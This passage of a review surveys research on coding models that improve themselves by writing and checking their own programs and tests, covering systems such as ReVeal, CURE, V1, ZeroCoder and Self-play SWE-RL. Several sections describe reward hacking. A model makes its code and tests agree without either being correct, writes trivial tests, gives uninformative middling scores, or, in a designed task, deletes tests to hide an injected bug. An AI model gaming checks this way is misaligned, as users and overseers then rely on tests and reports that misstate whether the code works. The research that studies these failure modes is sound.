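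There is less direct evidence for code. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gureja and colleagues in which self-verification removed incorrect code but could also remove useful variety. It concludes that the gap is not universal and depends on the difficulty of the problem, the generator and the verifier.

### The filtering rule

The effect of a yes-or-no verifier on a single task is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share p of the model's programs are correct, and that the verifier accepts correct programs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Correct accepted programs then make up pt of all programs, and wrong accepted ones make up (1 − p)f. The accuracy among accepted programs is

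p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Subtracting the original accuracy gives

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This difference is also the generation-verification gap for the task. The denominator is the share of programs that the verifier accepts, so it is positive unless the verifier rejects everything. If the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, p(1 − p) is positive too. Filtering therefore raises accuracy exactly when t is greater than f. The difference t − f is called Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for a simplified model of reinforcement learning, and the paper's training experiments on Python tasks agreed with it.

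The size of the improvement is clearer in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong programs:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (t / f) · p / (1 − p).

J shows whether filtering raises or lowers accuracy, and the ratio t/f shows by how much. A verifier that rejects most correct programs can still be a good filter if it rejects nearly all the wrong ones, as GPT-4o's tests for LiveCodeBench problems did in the last section. Out of every 100 programs, 46 were correct. The tests accepted about 14 of those and only one or two of the wrong ones, so roughly nine in ten accepted programs were correct.

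A model trained on the accepted programs would not necessarily be right nine times in ten, because the formula applies to each task separately and the accepted programs probably came mostly from easier tasks. If a model always solved 46% of its tasks and never solved the others, a perfect filter would keep only correct programs for tasks the model could already solve. The model would learn nothing from training on them.

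### Several rounds, and a shared misreading

For illustration, suppose the model solves every task 30% of the time, and its tests accept 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 programs, 27 correct and 14 wrong ones pass, so accuracy among the accepted programs is 27/41, or about 66%. If the retrained model matches this accuracy and the process repeats, each round multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 4.5 (90/20). Accuracy rises to about 90% after the second round and 97.5% after the third.

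Filtering can instead lower accuracy on tasks like the login rule, where the code and the tests usually share a misreading. A program with the misreading nearly always passes these tests, while a correct one passes only if the tests omit the value 3. If correct programs pass with probability t = 0.4 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.9, then 12 of the 30 correct programs and 63 of the 70 wrong ones pass, and accuracy falls from 30% to 12/75, or 16%.

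The table shows what happens if such tasks are 20% of the total.

| Round | Ordinary tasks (%) | Misread tasks (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 65.9 | 16.0 | 55.9 |
| 2 | 89.7 | 7.8 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 3.6 | 78.7 |

The average keeps rising towards 80% while the misread tasks approach zero, so anyone who followed only the average would conclude that the process was working well. Measuring J for all tasks together would not reveal the problem either. At the start, the tests accept 80% of correct programs and 34% of wrong ones overall, so the combined J is 0.46, well above zero, even though it is −0.5 on the misread tasks. Real test suites can hide local faults in a similar way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrong solutions did not increase on average, but rewards for buggy programs clustered on particular tasks.

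The same arithmetic produces the pattern that Song and colleagues found in pass@k. At the start, 100 attempts would almost certainly solve any task, so pass@100 is close to 100%. After eight rounds, average pass@1 has risen to 80%, but pass@100 has fallen to about 81% because correct programs for the misread tasks have become very rare.

### What the calculation assumes

The illustration assumes that the retrained model reproduces the accepted programs in the same proportions. Song and colleagues note that training often comes close to this, so the assumption is a reasonable approximation. But a model also generalises from one task to another, so practice on ordinary tasks might help it read the login rule correctly, or a habit learned from the misread tasks might spread to other tasks.

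The assumption that t and f stay fixed is much less realistic. If the model reuses the same tests in the second round, every program it has learned to reproduce has already passed them. Both t and f are then 1, so J is 0 and accuracy on ordinary tasks stays at 66%. Reaching 90% would require new tests whose mistakes are independent of those in the old tests. The model can write new tests, but they may well reflect the same misunderstandings.

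This helps explain why real gains flatten out so early. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models self-improvement with equations in which progress slows as the gap between solving and verifying shrinks, and the gap may never reach zero. A model could therefore stop improving noticeably while still somewhat better at judging answers than at producing them.

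A model that becomes better at solving problems does not necessarily become better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, then tested how well they judged another model's solutions. Judging accuracy hardly changed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the 3-billion model, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the 7-billion model. Learning to judge, however, can improve solving. The 1.5-billion model averaged 21.7% on six mathematics benchmarks after training only to judge its own answers, against 20.2% after ordinary training to solve problems. This was not a closed loop, though, because the correct verdicts came from reference answers.

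Finally, the illustration assumes that each type of task keeps its share of the training data. The tests accept 41% of programs for ordinary tasks but 75% for misread ones, so without correction, the misread tasks, whose tests are faulty, would grow from 20% of the data to 31% after one round. Developers can prevent this by keeping an equal number of programs per task, so this is the easiest of the three assumptions to satisfy.

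### Better use of old ability, or new ability?

If p is 0, filtering leaves it at 0 no matter how good the verifier is. Rad and colleagues find the same barrier in their model of reinforcement learning. On this view, a model that learns from its own successes can come to produce rare solutions often, but it can't learn solutions it had no chance of producing.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give this view a theoretical basis. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a model can't create information by processing its own output. It can, however, make hidden knowledge easier to reach. For example, a model can easily calculate the probability of a complete answer, but finding its most probable answer may require an impractically long search. The paper uses "sharpening" to mean training that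 shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly. In many of the paper's tests, sampling 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model beat the usual method of taking the most likely next token at every step. Training can then build that choice into the model, so that users get the benefit without the 50 samples.

The pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that training did little more than this for the models they tested. The starting model could also solve nearly all the coding problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues consider pass@k especially reliable for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck.

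That argument depends on the tests being strong. If a test suite had an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong program, it would have a 92% chance of accepting at least one out of 256. Such errors could inflate either model's results, but would probably inflate the starting model's more because its output is more varied.

A pass@k curve can also miss part of what training adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 competition mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.4%. Sharpening the original model directly, by sampling in a way that favours answers it was already likely to give, produced no consistent gain on these problems, even though the pass@k results alone make training look like sharpening.

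They then had the original model write the text but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model alone. Training had evidently improved some decisions, even though the trained model's own pass@256 showed no benefit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this does not prove that new reasoning paths exist, and the combination's lead over the original model could still be due to chance.

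The best evidence for new ability comes from a coding experiment. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that a model could not have learned the solutions from existing text. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each (0% pass@128). Rewarding the model only when it passed every test didn't work, because no attempt earned the reward. The researchers then tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed, but this stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still fully solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. At that point they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Little changed for roughly 450 more steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to almost 100%, including on puzzles outside the training set.

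The model's original chance of success may not have been exactly zero, even though it failed all 128 attempts. But it was so low that ordinary filtering would have had no correct solutions to keep, and partial credit helped the model reach solutions it could not find by repeated attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which may explain this result. Suppose a program needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the program about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. That is a very large improvement for a user, though whether it counts as a new ability or as ten improved old ones is partly a matter of definition.

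Sun and colleagues conclude that training can do either, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty of the tasks. However, the puzzles came with tests that the model had not written, so their result is not evidence for a closed loop. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, it needs some external structure before it can learn from rewards. New information from another source can also help. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the smaller model's results at every k they tested.

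Running code is another source of new information. The data-processing inequality applies to a model that works only on its own output, but an interpreter is outside the model. Running code can show that a program crashes, that one version is faster than another, or that a library function returns something unexpected, even if the model's weights don't already contain that information. Yue and colleagues suggest that current training may lack repeated interaction with an environment, and researchers have reported higher pass@k for ReVeal, which trains one model to write and run both code and tests. However, running code only adds information about what programs do, not about what the user wanted.

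## Training one model to write both code and tests

One remedy for the faulty self-written tests described earlier is to train the model to write better ones. Since 2025, several research groups have trained a single model to write both programs and tests, hoping that progress in each would help the other. The main difficulty is designing the reward, because a model that writes both can make them agree without making either correct.

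### ReVeal, step by step

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to work in a loop. Given a competition problem, the model writes a program, considers how it might fail, and writes tests, each with an input and an expected output. A Python interpreter runs the program on these inputs and returns the actual outputs, a pass or fail for each test, and any error messages. The model uses these results to revise the program and write more tests. Each program and its tests make up one turn, and training allowed at most three turns per problem.

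The training set contained 11,151 problems from TACO, a public collection of competition problems. Each came with a reference solution and a set of tests that the solution passes. These supply three rewards. If a_k is the share of the dataset's tests that the program in turn k passes, then

final reward = 5 × (a_k of the last program) + 1,

improvement reward = 5 × (a_k − a_{k−1}),

test reward = valid tests / tests written.

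The final reward adds one point if the model follows the required format and subtracts one if it doesn't. A test counts as valid if the reference solution passes it. The first program has no predecessor, so it earns 5 × a_1 instead of the improvement reward.

Suppose the first program passes 40% of the dataset's tests. The model then writes four tests of its own, three of them valid, and a second program that passes 80% of the dataset's tests. It receives 0.75 points for its tests and 5 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.4 = 2 points for the improvement. If the second program is the last, the final reward is 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5.

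All the text the model wrote for the problem receives the final reward of 5 points. The second program also receives the 2 points for improvement, for a total of 7. The first round of tests receives the same 2 points plus its own 0.75, for a total of 7.75. Training then makes text more likely if its reward was higher than a second network predicted at that point.

Tests are rewarded for improvement in the program as well as for validity, because a test that every program passes is valid but useless. A test that exposes a real fault is more likely to lead to a better program, so rewarding improvement encourages tests that find faults.

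### Why the code earns nothing for passing the model's own tests

Rewarding a program for passing tests the model has just written can reward faulty code. In the login example, the faulty condition `failures >= 3` passed every test that came from the same misreading, so it would earn full marks. The model could do even better by writing tests that every program passes. If the reward depends on the dataset's tests instead, a program gains nothing from weak tests or from a misreading shared by the model's code and tests.

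A less obvious danger comes from how reinforcement learning usually assigns credit. A reward normally counts towards everything the model wrote before it, so a reward for valid tests would also count towards the program that preceded them. Training could then reinforce a wrong program because good tests followed it, even though the tests' validity is checked against the reference solution, not the program. ReVeal therefore applies the test reward only to the text of the tests.

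The conference version of *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses another design, in which the tester earns reward for correctly judging whether the program works. The model could then earn this reward by writing obviously broken programs, because these are the easiest to judge.

### What ReVeal gained

The first version started from DAPO-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, ReVeal solved 36.9% of problems after one turn, 39.5% after three and 42.4% after 19. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one program per problem and no tests, reached 36.5%. ReVeal was therefore only 0.4 points ahead after one turn, and nearly all of its advantage came from using more turns.

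The turn-by-turn rewards added little in a comparison that started from a different model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training with the final reward alone gave 37.5% after six turns, and adding the turn-by-turn rewards raised this to 38.0%. Single-turn training gave 33.9%.

The conference version uses newer problems, from February to May 2025. It allows up to 25 turns but keeps only the last three in the model's context. ReVeal's score rises from 34.8% at turn 1 to 38.7% at turn 25, against 32.8% for single-turn training. The scores are lower than before mainly because the problems are different, as the single-turn result fell too. ReVeal's lead at turn 1 has grown to 2.0 points, which is better evidence than its turn-25 score that the model itself writes better programs. But the lead is not consistent with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose first program was right 37.3%, 40.6% or 38.6%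 of the time after ReVeal training with one, three or five turns, compared with 39.0% after single-turn training.

The case for the turn-by-turn rewards is also somewhat stronger in the conference version. After eight turns, training with all three rewards gave 37.7% on LiveCodeBench, against 36.1% with the final reward alone. That difference is about two problems, since Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, count 131 LiveCodeBench problems from the same months. On CodeContests, another set of competition problems, the figures were 30.4% and 27.4%. Leaving out only the reward for valid tests made no clear difference on LiveCodeBench (38.0%) but lowered the CodeContests result to 28.2%.

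Jin and colleagues also combined trained and untrained models to find out which role mattered. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Writes the code | Writes the tests | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 28.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Single-turn training | Single-turn training | 33.4 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Starting model | ReVeal | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
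| ReVeal | Starting model | 34.6 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| ReVeal | ReVeal | 34.8 | 37.2 | 37.7 |

At turn 8, replacing the starting model's code writer with ReVeal's adds 5.0 points when the starting model writes the tests and 3.9 when ReVeal does. Replacing the tester instead adds 2.0 points when the starting model writes the code and 0.9 when ReVeal does, so better code writing accounts for most of the gain. The trained tester matters more in later turns. Between turns 5 and 8, results keep rising slightly with it but level off or slip without it.

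Revisions guided by the trained tester also broke fewer correct programs. In the experiments by Chen, Tao and colleagues described earlier, every model lost accuracy on HumanEval when it revised programs to satisfy its own tests. ReVeal reports that 0.0% of initially correct programs became wrong after up to 25 turns on LiveCodeBench.

Jin and colleagues also argue that ReVeal lets the model solve problems it could not solve at all before training. With up to ten turns per attempt, ReVeal had a higher pass@k than the starting model at every k from 1 to 128, while single-turn training beat the starting model only below k = 32. But each ReVeal attempt can contain ten programs, so its pass@128 can draw on 1,280 programs, against 128 for the starting model. The comparison therefore shows that the loop searches well, but it is weak evidence of new ability.

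### Where the correct answers came from

ReVeal's training depended on correct answers throughout. It scored every program with the dataset's tests and every test the model wrote with a reference solution. During training, the interpreter ran the model's program only on tests that the reference solution had passed, and the feedback marked the rest as wrong. With this help, the share of the model's tests that were valid rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%.

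When the trained model works on new problems, it has no reference solution and must rely on its own tests, all of which the interpreter runs. Some of their content still comes from people, because the model is instructed to copy any sample tests from the problem statement. Competition problems usually include a few sample tests, but bug reports often include none.

ReVeal is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to check its own work and then do so unaided, but not that it can bootstrap its own ability, because the training signal came from outside the model.

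### Rewarding tests for what they reject

Other systems divide the work differently. CURE (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*) trains one model as both coder and tester but has no revision loop. UTRL (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026, *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*) trains two models that start as copies of the same one. TCS (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*) trains one model in two stages. V1 replaces tests with direct judgements.

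| System | Reward for code | Reward for tests or judgements | Outside check in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Passing the dataset's tests, and improving | Valid tests, and improvement in the next program | Tests and reference solutions |
| CURE | Passing the dataset's tests | Accepting correct programs and rejecting wrong ones | Tests |
| UTRL | Passing the other model's valid tests | Valid tests that reject the other model's programs | Reference solutions |
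| TCS | Passing the dataset's tests | Valid tests, later only those that expose a given wrong program | Tests and reference solutions |
| V1 | Passing all the dataset's tests | Confident and correct scores | Tests |

In CURE, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and every program runs on every test. The dataset's own tests determine which programs are correct. If a new test accepts all the correct programs, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects even one correct program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts. Suppose six programs are correct and ten are wrong. A test that accepts all six correct programs and rejects seven of the wrong ones earns 7. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts four wrong ones earns −4. A trivial test that accepts every program earns 0.

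Wang and colleagues derive this reward by asking when the program that passes the most tests is likely to be correct. Let u be the probability that a test is valid, a the probability that a wrong program passes a valid test, and b the probability that it passes an invalid one. They assume that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is then

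μ = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b.

If μ is positive, enough tests will almost certainly put the correct program ahead. μ is J from the filtering rule, with t = u and f = ua + (1 − u)b. Raising u alone would increase the share of valid tests, but the model can do that by writing easy tests that also let more wrong programs through. This happened in CURE's ablation. When a test earned 1 for accepting all correct programs and 0 otherwise, wrong programs passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

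On average across five benchmarks and two Qwen2.5 models, CURE raised the accuracy of tests by 37.8 percentage points and that of single programs by 5.3. When the model used 16 of its own tests to choose among 16 programs, the accuracy of the chosen program rose by 9.0 points. Program accuracy improved much less for Qwen3-4B, a stronger model. On LiveCodeBench, its test accuracy rose from 50.9% to 86.8%, but its program accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 74.9%.

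CURE needs no ground-truth code, as Wang and colleagues say, but it does need ground-truth tests. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes the same point. One further experiment comes closer to removing the need for ground-truth tests. The trained Qwen3-4B model wrote tests that served as the reward for training a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the gains were similar to those from ground-truth tests. However, Qwen3-4B had itself learned to write tests using ground-truth tests.

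UTRL, by contrast, needs reference programs but no tests. In one example from the paper, the tester writes five tests, and the reference solution passes three of them. These three valid tests reject four of the code writer's six programs, so the tester's reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. A second reward is the share of tests that are valid. A tester could maximise that share by writing one trivial test, so if it writes fewer tests than a set minimum, UTRL divides the number of valid tests by that minimum instead. With a minimum of ten, for example, a single valid test would give a reward of 0.1.

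The code writer's reward is the share of valid tests its code passes. Checking against the reference solution has already removed the invalid tests, so the code writer gets no reward for matching a wrong expected output. On 945 TACO problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way solved 15.3%, close to the 15.9% it solved when trained on the dataset's own tests. When the reward came from tests written by GPT-4o, it solved less than 12%.

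This is a strong result for self-written tests, but it relies on a reference program, which is a very powerful outside check. That program gives the right output for any valid input, so the tester mainly has to find inputs on which programs fail. The contest between the two models also ended early, with no notable gain from a third round. After the first round, the tester rejected 62.6% of the programs. Training the code writer cut this to 37.5%, and more training of the tester raised it to 44.7%. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because a valid test can't reject a correct program and the code writer was producing more of those. Lee and colleagues expect a larger tester to keep the contest going for longer.

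TCS addresses a different problem. A demanding reward may give a weak model nothing to learn from. TCS ultimately aims to train the model to write a test that the reference solution passes and a particular wrong program fails. At first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never wrote such a test, so the first stage rewards any test that agrees with the reference solution, unless it copies an example from the problem statement. The second stage begins when about three quarters of the tests are valid.

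Training greatly improved this small model's tests. Before training, 5.63% of its programs for TACO problems were correct, and using its own tests to choose the best of 16 programs raised that only to 5.78%. After training, single programs were correct 12.31% of the time and the chosen ones 20.52%. Xu and colleagues still found that the public tests supplied with the problems could be better than the model's own for choosing a program.

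TCS and ReVeal let the tester read the program, so it can write tests that target that program. This also gives a single model more opportunity to make its code and tests agree. *Code-A1* (2026) argues that self-play within one model must hide the code from the tester to prevent such collusion. It instead uses two models with opposing rewards, so the tester can safely read the code. TCS and ReVeal rely mainly on a reference solution to expose wrong tests, including those that the model's own code passes.

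### Judging two programs at once

V1 has the model judge programs instead of testing them. The model reads two of its own programs for the same problem and scores each from 1 to 10, and V1 rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The dataset's tests determine whether each program is correct (1) or wrong (0). A score within 0.2 of that value gets 1 minus its error, any other score gets 0, and the reward is the average for the two programs. For example, if a correct program's rescaled score is 0.9 and a wrong one's is 0.3, the first gets 0.9 and the second gets 0, so the reward is 0.45.

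Singh and colleagues found that training failed without the cut-off. The model could guarantee itself a reward of 0.5 by giving every program a score of 0.5, and it learned to give middling scores that did not distinguish between programs. The cut-off reduces the reward for such scores to zero.

A second failure occurred when the judge trained on pairs in which both programs were wrong. The model could drift towards writing empty or trivial programs, which are very easy to score correctly. The code writer still earned reward only from the dataset's tests, but both roles' rewards trained the same weights, so the model could gain more reward from easier judging than it lost from worse code. V1 prevents this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

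Singh and colleagues compared V1 with ordinary reinforcement learning, using eight samples per problem for each. The ordinary method used all eight to write programs, while V1 used four for programs and four for judgements. A single program from the V1-trained model was still correct more often, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two periods of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. This fits Chen, Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that learning to judge mathematics answers can improve a model's ability to solve problems. It is also clearer evidence of improved ability than a gain from extra turns, because the new model gets no more attempts than the old one.

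All these training experiments used short, self-contained problems rather than repositories. V1's comparison method was also tested on real repository issues, but without the joint training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, then compared them using only the issue and the patches. The first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, the patch with the best individual score solved 28.3%, and the patch that did best in direct comparisons solved 33.3%. The model can therefore choose better among its patches without outside answers, although this process doesn't change the model itself.

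### Agent0-VL and its own scores

*Agent0-VL* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious claim, that a model can improve itself with no external reward. The model takes images as well as text and works mainly on geometry, charts and visual reasoning. As Solver, it reasons through a problem in steps and can call tools, for example to run Python or enlarge part of an image. As Verifier, it rechecks the steps, using tools where they help, and gives each one a score from −1 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short critique. If the confidence is below 0.7, the Verifier proposes a repair and the Solver tries the step again.

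The reward for a step is

r_t = tool term + score × confidence − role penalty − repair cost,

where the tool term rewards correct tool results, the role penalty discourages the two roles from drifting apart, and the repair cost discourages unnecessary repairs. The total is a weighted reward for the final outcome plus the sum of the step rewards, with later steps counting for less. A step with a score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.72 from the model's own judgement. It contributes just as much if the step is wrong and the Verifier has made the same mistake as the Solver, unless a tool result exposes it.

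The claim of no external reward applies only to the last phase of training. The model first learned from about 200,000 worked examples that GPT-5 and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B had helped produce. Liu, Xiong and colleagues then trained it for two epochs with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which correctness was defined externally, to prevent an early collapse. The last phase was one epoch on what they call purely internal process rewards, although the formula for the total reward still includes the final outcome.

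The 7-billion-parameter version's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 57.3% to 60.5%, 63.6% and then 65.5% over three iterations. The third gain was the smallest, at 1.9 points. These averages may be inflated, because some of the reinforcement learning problems came from MathVerse, MathVista, WeMath and ChartQA, which are also among the eight benchmarks. The model also improved on benchmarks other than those four, including MathVision, where it rose from 25.1% to 37.3%.

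It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the model's own scores. With supervised training alone, the model averaged 51.8% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for the starting model and 59.4% for the full system. Reinforcement learning was clearly important, but this comparison doesn't separate the phase that used an external measure of correctness from the phase that didn't. Removing tools lowered the average to 53.1%, which suggests checking by calculation helped more than checking by reading alone.

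Agent0-VL is at most indirect evidence about coding agents. None of its benchmarks require a program as the answer. A Python calculation can settle whether a step in a geometry problem is right because the problem specifies what to calculate. A bug report, however, often leaves unclear what the program should do. Agent0-VL's results support using tools in self-checking, but they don't show that a coding agent could score its own patches and learn from the scores.

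### Training on agreement alone

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a closed loop for code. It uses no reference programs or trusted tests. For each problem, one model writes a set of programs and a set of tests, and every program runs on every test. A selection rule then picks a group of programs and tests that agree with one another. One rule chooses the programs that pass the most tests, and another looks for a large group of programs with identical test results. Programs in the chosen group get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

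A test gets a reward of 1 if a program from the chosen group passes it. A test that is always true would also get this reward, so ZeroCoder adds a second one. A standard tool creates altered versions of the chosen program by making small changes, such as replacing one comparison with another, and the second reward grows with the share of these versions that the test rejects. A test that is always true rejects none of them, so its total stays at 1. A test that rejects six out of ten gets a total of 1.6 early in training and 1.9 at the end, when the second reward counts for more.

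This prevents trivial tests but not shared mistakes. If the correct rule is to lock the account at four failures but most of the programs lock it at three, the chosen program will probably make the same mistake. A test that expects a lock at three will then pass the chosen program and fail an altered version that locks at four, so it will earn a high reward for rejecting the correct rule.

Without any labels, the method nevertheless improved the code of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by an average of 14.5% relative to the starting model, and its tests by 15.6%. This is direct evidence that a model can improve its programs from agreement and execution alone, at least on problems where its correct programs tend to agree with one another.

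Fan and colleagues also found that the selection rules become less effective during training. Each rule makes a fixed assumption about how reliable the programs and tests are, but their reliability changes as the model learns. The rule then chooses worse groups, and the rewards become noisier. The researchers readjusted the rule during training, using as few as ten problems with known answers. The improvement in code rose from 14.5% to 21.6%, so about a third of the larger gain depended on this small outside check.

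## Self-play: inventing bugs and repairing them

The coding systems in the last section all trained on existing problems. A model that can check its solutions still needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. In self-play, a model sets its own tasks and learns from solving them, so in principle the tasks can get harder as the model improves.

### Why difficulty matters

Several of the systems below use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

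advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

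1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model attempts a task four times, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 87.5% when it solves the task half the time, but only 18.5% when it solves it 5% or 95% of the time. A fixed set of tasks can therefore run out of useful ones as the model improves.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to propose small programming tasks and to solve them. In the simplest kind of task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input. In other tasks, it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

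The proposer's reward is zero if all attempts at its task succeed or all fail. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a task the model solves in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75. Training started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Training raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model from 56.6% to 61.6% on three code benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Some of this gain probably comes from better use of existing ability. The general Qwen2.5 model of the same size reached about 55% on code and 38% on mathematics after training, close to the 56.3% and 37.0% scored by the developer's own instruction-tuned version of that model.

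Absolute Zero avoids the oracle problem because its tasks concern only what a program does, not what it should do. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a person who could learn only from a Python interpreter could master Python but would miss everything in real codebases beyond the rules of the language. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), therefore builds its tasks from real repositories.

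### How Self-play SWE-RL makes a bug

SSR starts with a repository in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the software and its dependencies already installed. It gets no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. One model acts as both the injector, which breaks the code, and the solver, which repairs it.

The injector explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and submits a "bug artifact" made up of five files:

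- a script that runs a chosen set of tests
- a list of the files containing those tests
- a parser that converts the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a patch that introduces the bug
- a patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal it.

Suppose a repository correctly implements the login rule, locking an account after more than three failed logins, and has a test checking that the account stays open after three. The injector changes the code so that three failed logins lock the account. The test now fails, so the injector deletes it. The remaining tests pass, and the bug is hidden. Real injections are usually larger, because SSR can require a minimum number of changed files and failing tests.

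SSR then checks each artifact for consistency. The listed test files must exist in the original repository, enough tests must pass on the original code, and enough of those passing tests must fail once the bug is in place. Weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear. SSR also restores each changed file in turn, leaving the others broken, and reruns the original tests. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, SSR rejects the artifact. This prevents the injector from adding irrelevant changes to a bug.

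The solver receives the broken repository with the weakened tests. SSR first deletes the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code. Instead of a bug report, the prompt contains the test-weakening patch in reverse, which shows the tests that the injector removed. In the example, the solver would learn that three failures must leave the account open. After the solver submits its repair, SSR restores the original test files and runs them, so the solver gains nothing by editing the tests.

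If the solver's failed patch leaves the code broken in a new way, SSR can use the result as a new repair task, called a "higher-order" bug. These bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something, and are more varied than simple deletions. SSR stops after one round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

### The injection reward

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that fix a bug, usually out of eight. The injector's reward is

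- −1 if the bug fails the consistency checks
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise.

With α = 0.8, the value in the experiments, the rewards are as follows.

| Successful repairs | Solve rate s | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 − 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | −0.80 |

One success in eight earns the most, 0.775, but aiming for it is risky. A bug that the solver fixes one time in eight will defeat all eight attempts about a third of the time. If the solver fixes a bug with probability p, the injector's expected reward is

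1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)^8],

which is highest when p is roughly a quarter. The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise, so easier bugs raise its reward and usually lower the injector's.

Wei and colleagues got only slightly worse results when they replaced this reward with a simpler one that gave the injector 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one. They suggest that a solve rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to teach the injector what makes a bug suitably difficult.

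### What Self-play SWE-RL gained

The experiments used a version of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, from before its reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The standard error for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified is typically about two points, so the 10.4-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so what the model learned transferred to a different kind of task.

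Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on tasks prepared by people. This baseline used the same sandboxes and training settings but was also given issue descriptions, tests and the commands to run them. SSR scored higher than the baseline throughout training on both benchmarks. The paper plots this comparison without giving exact scores, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

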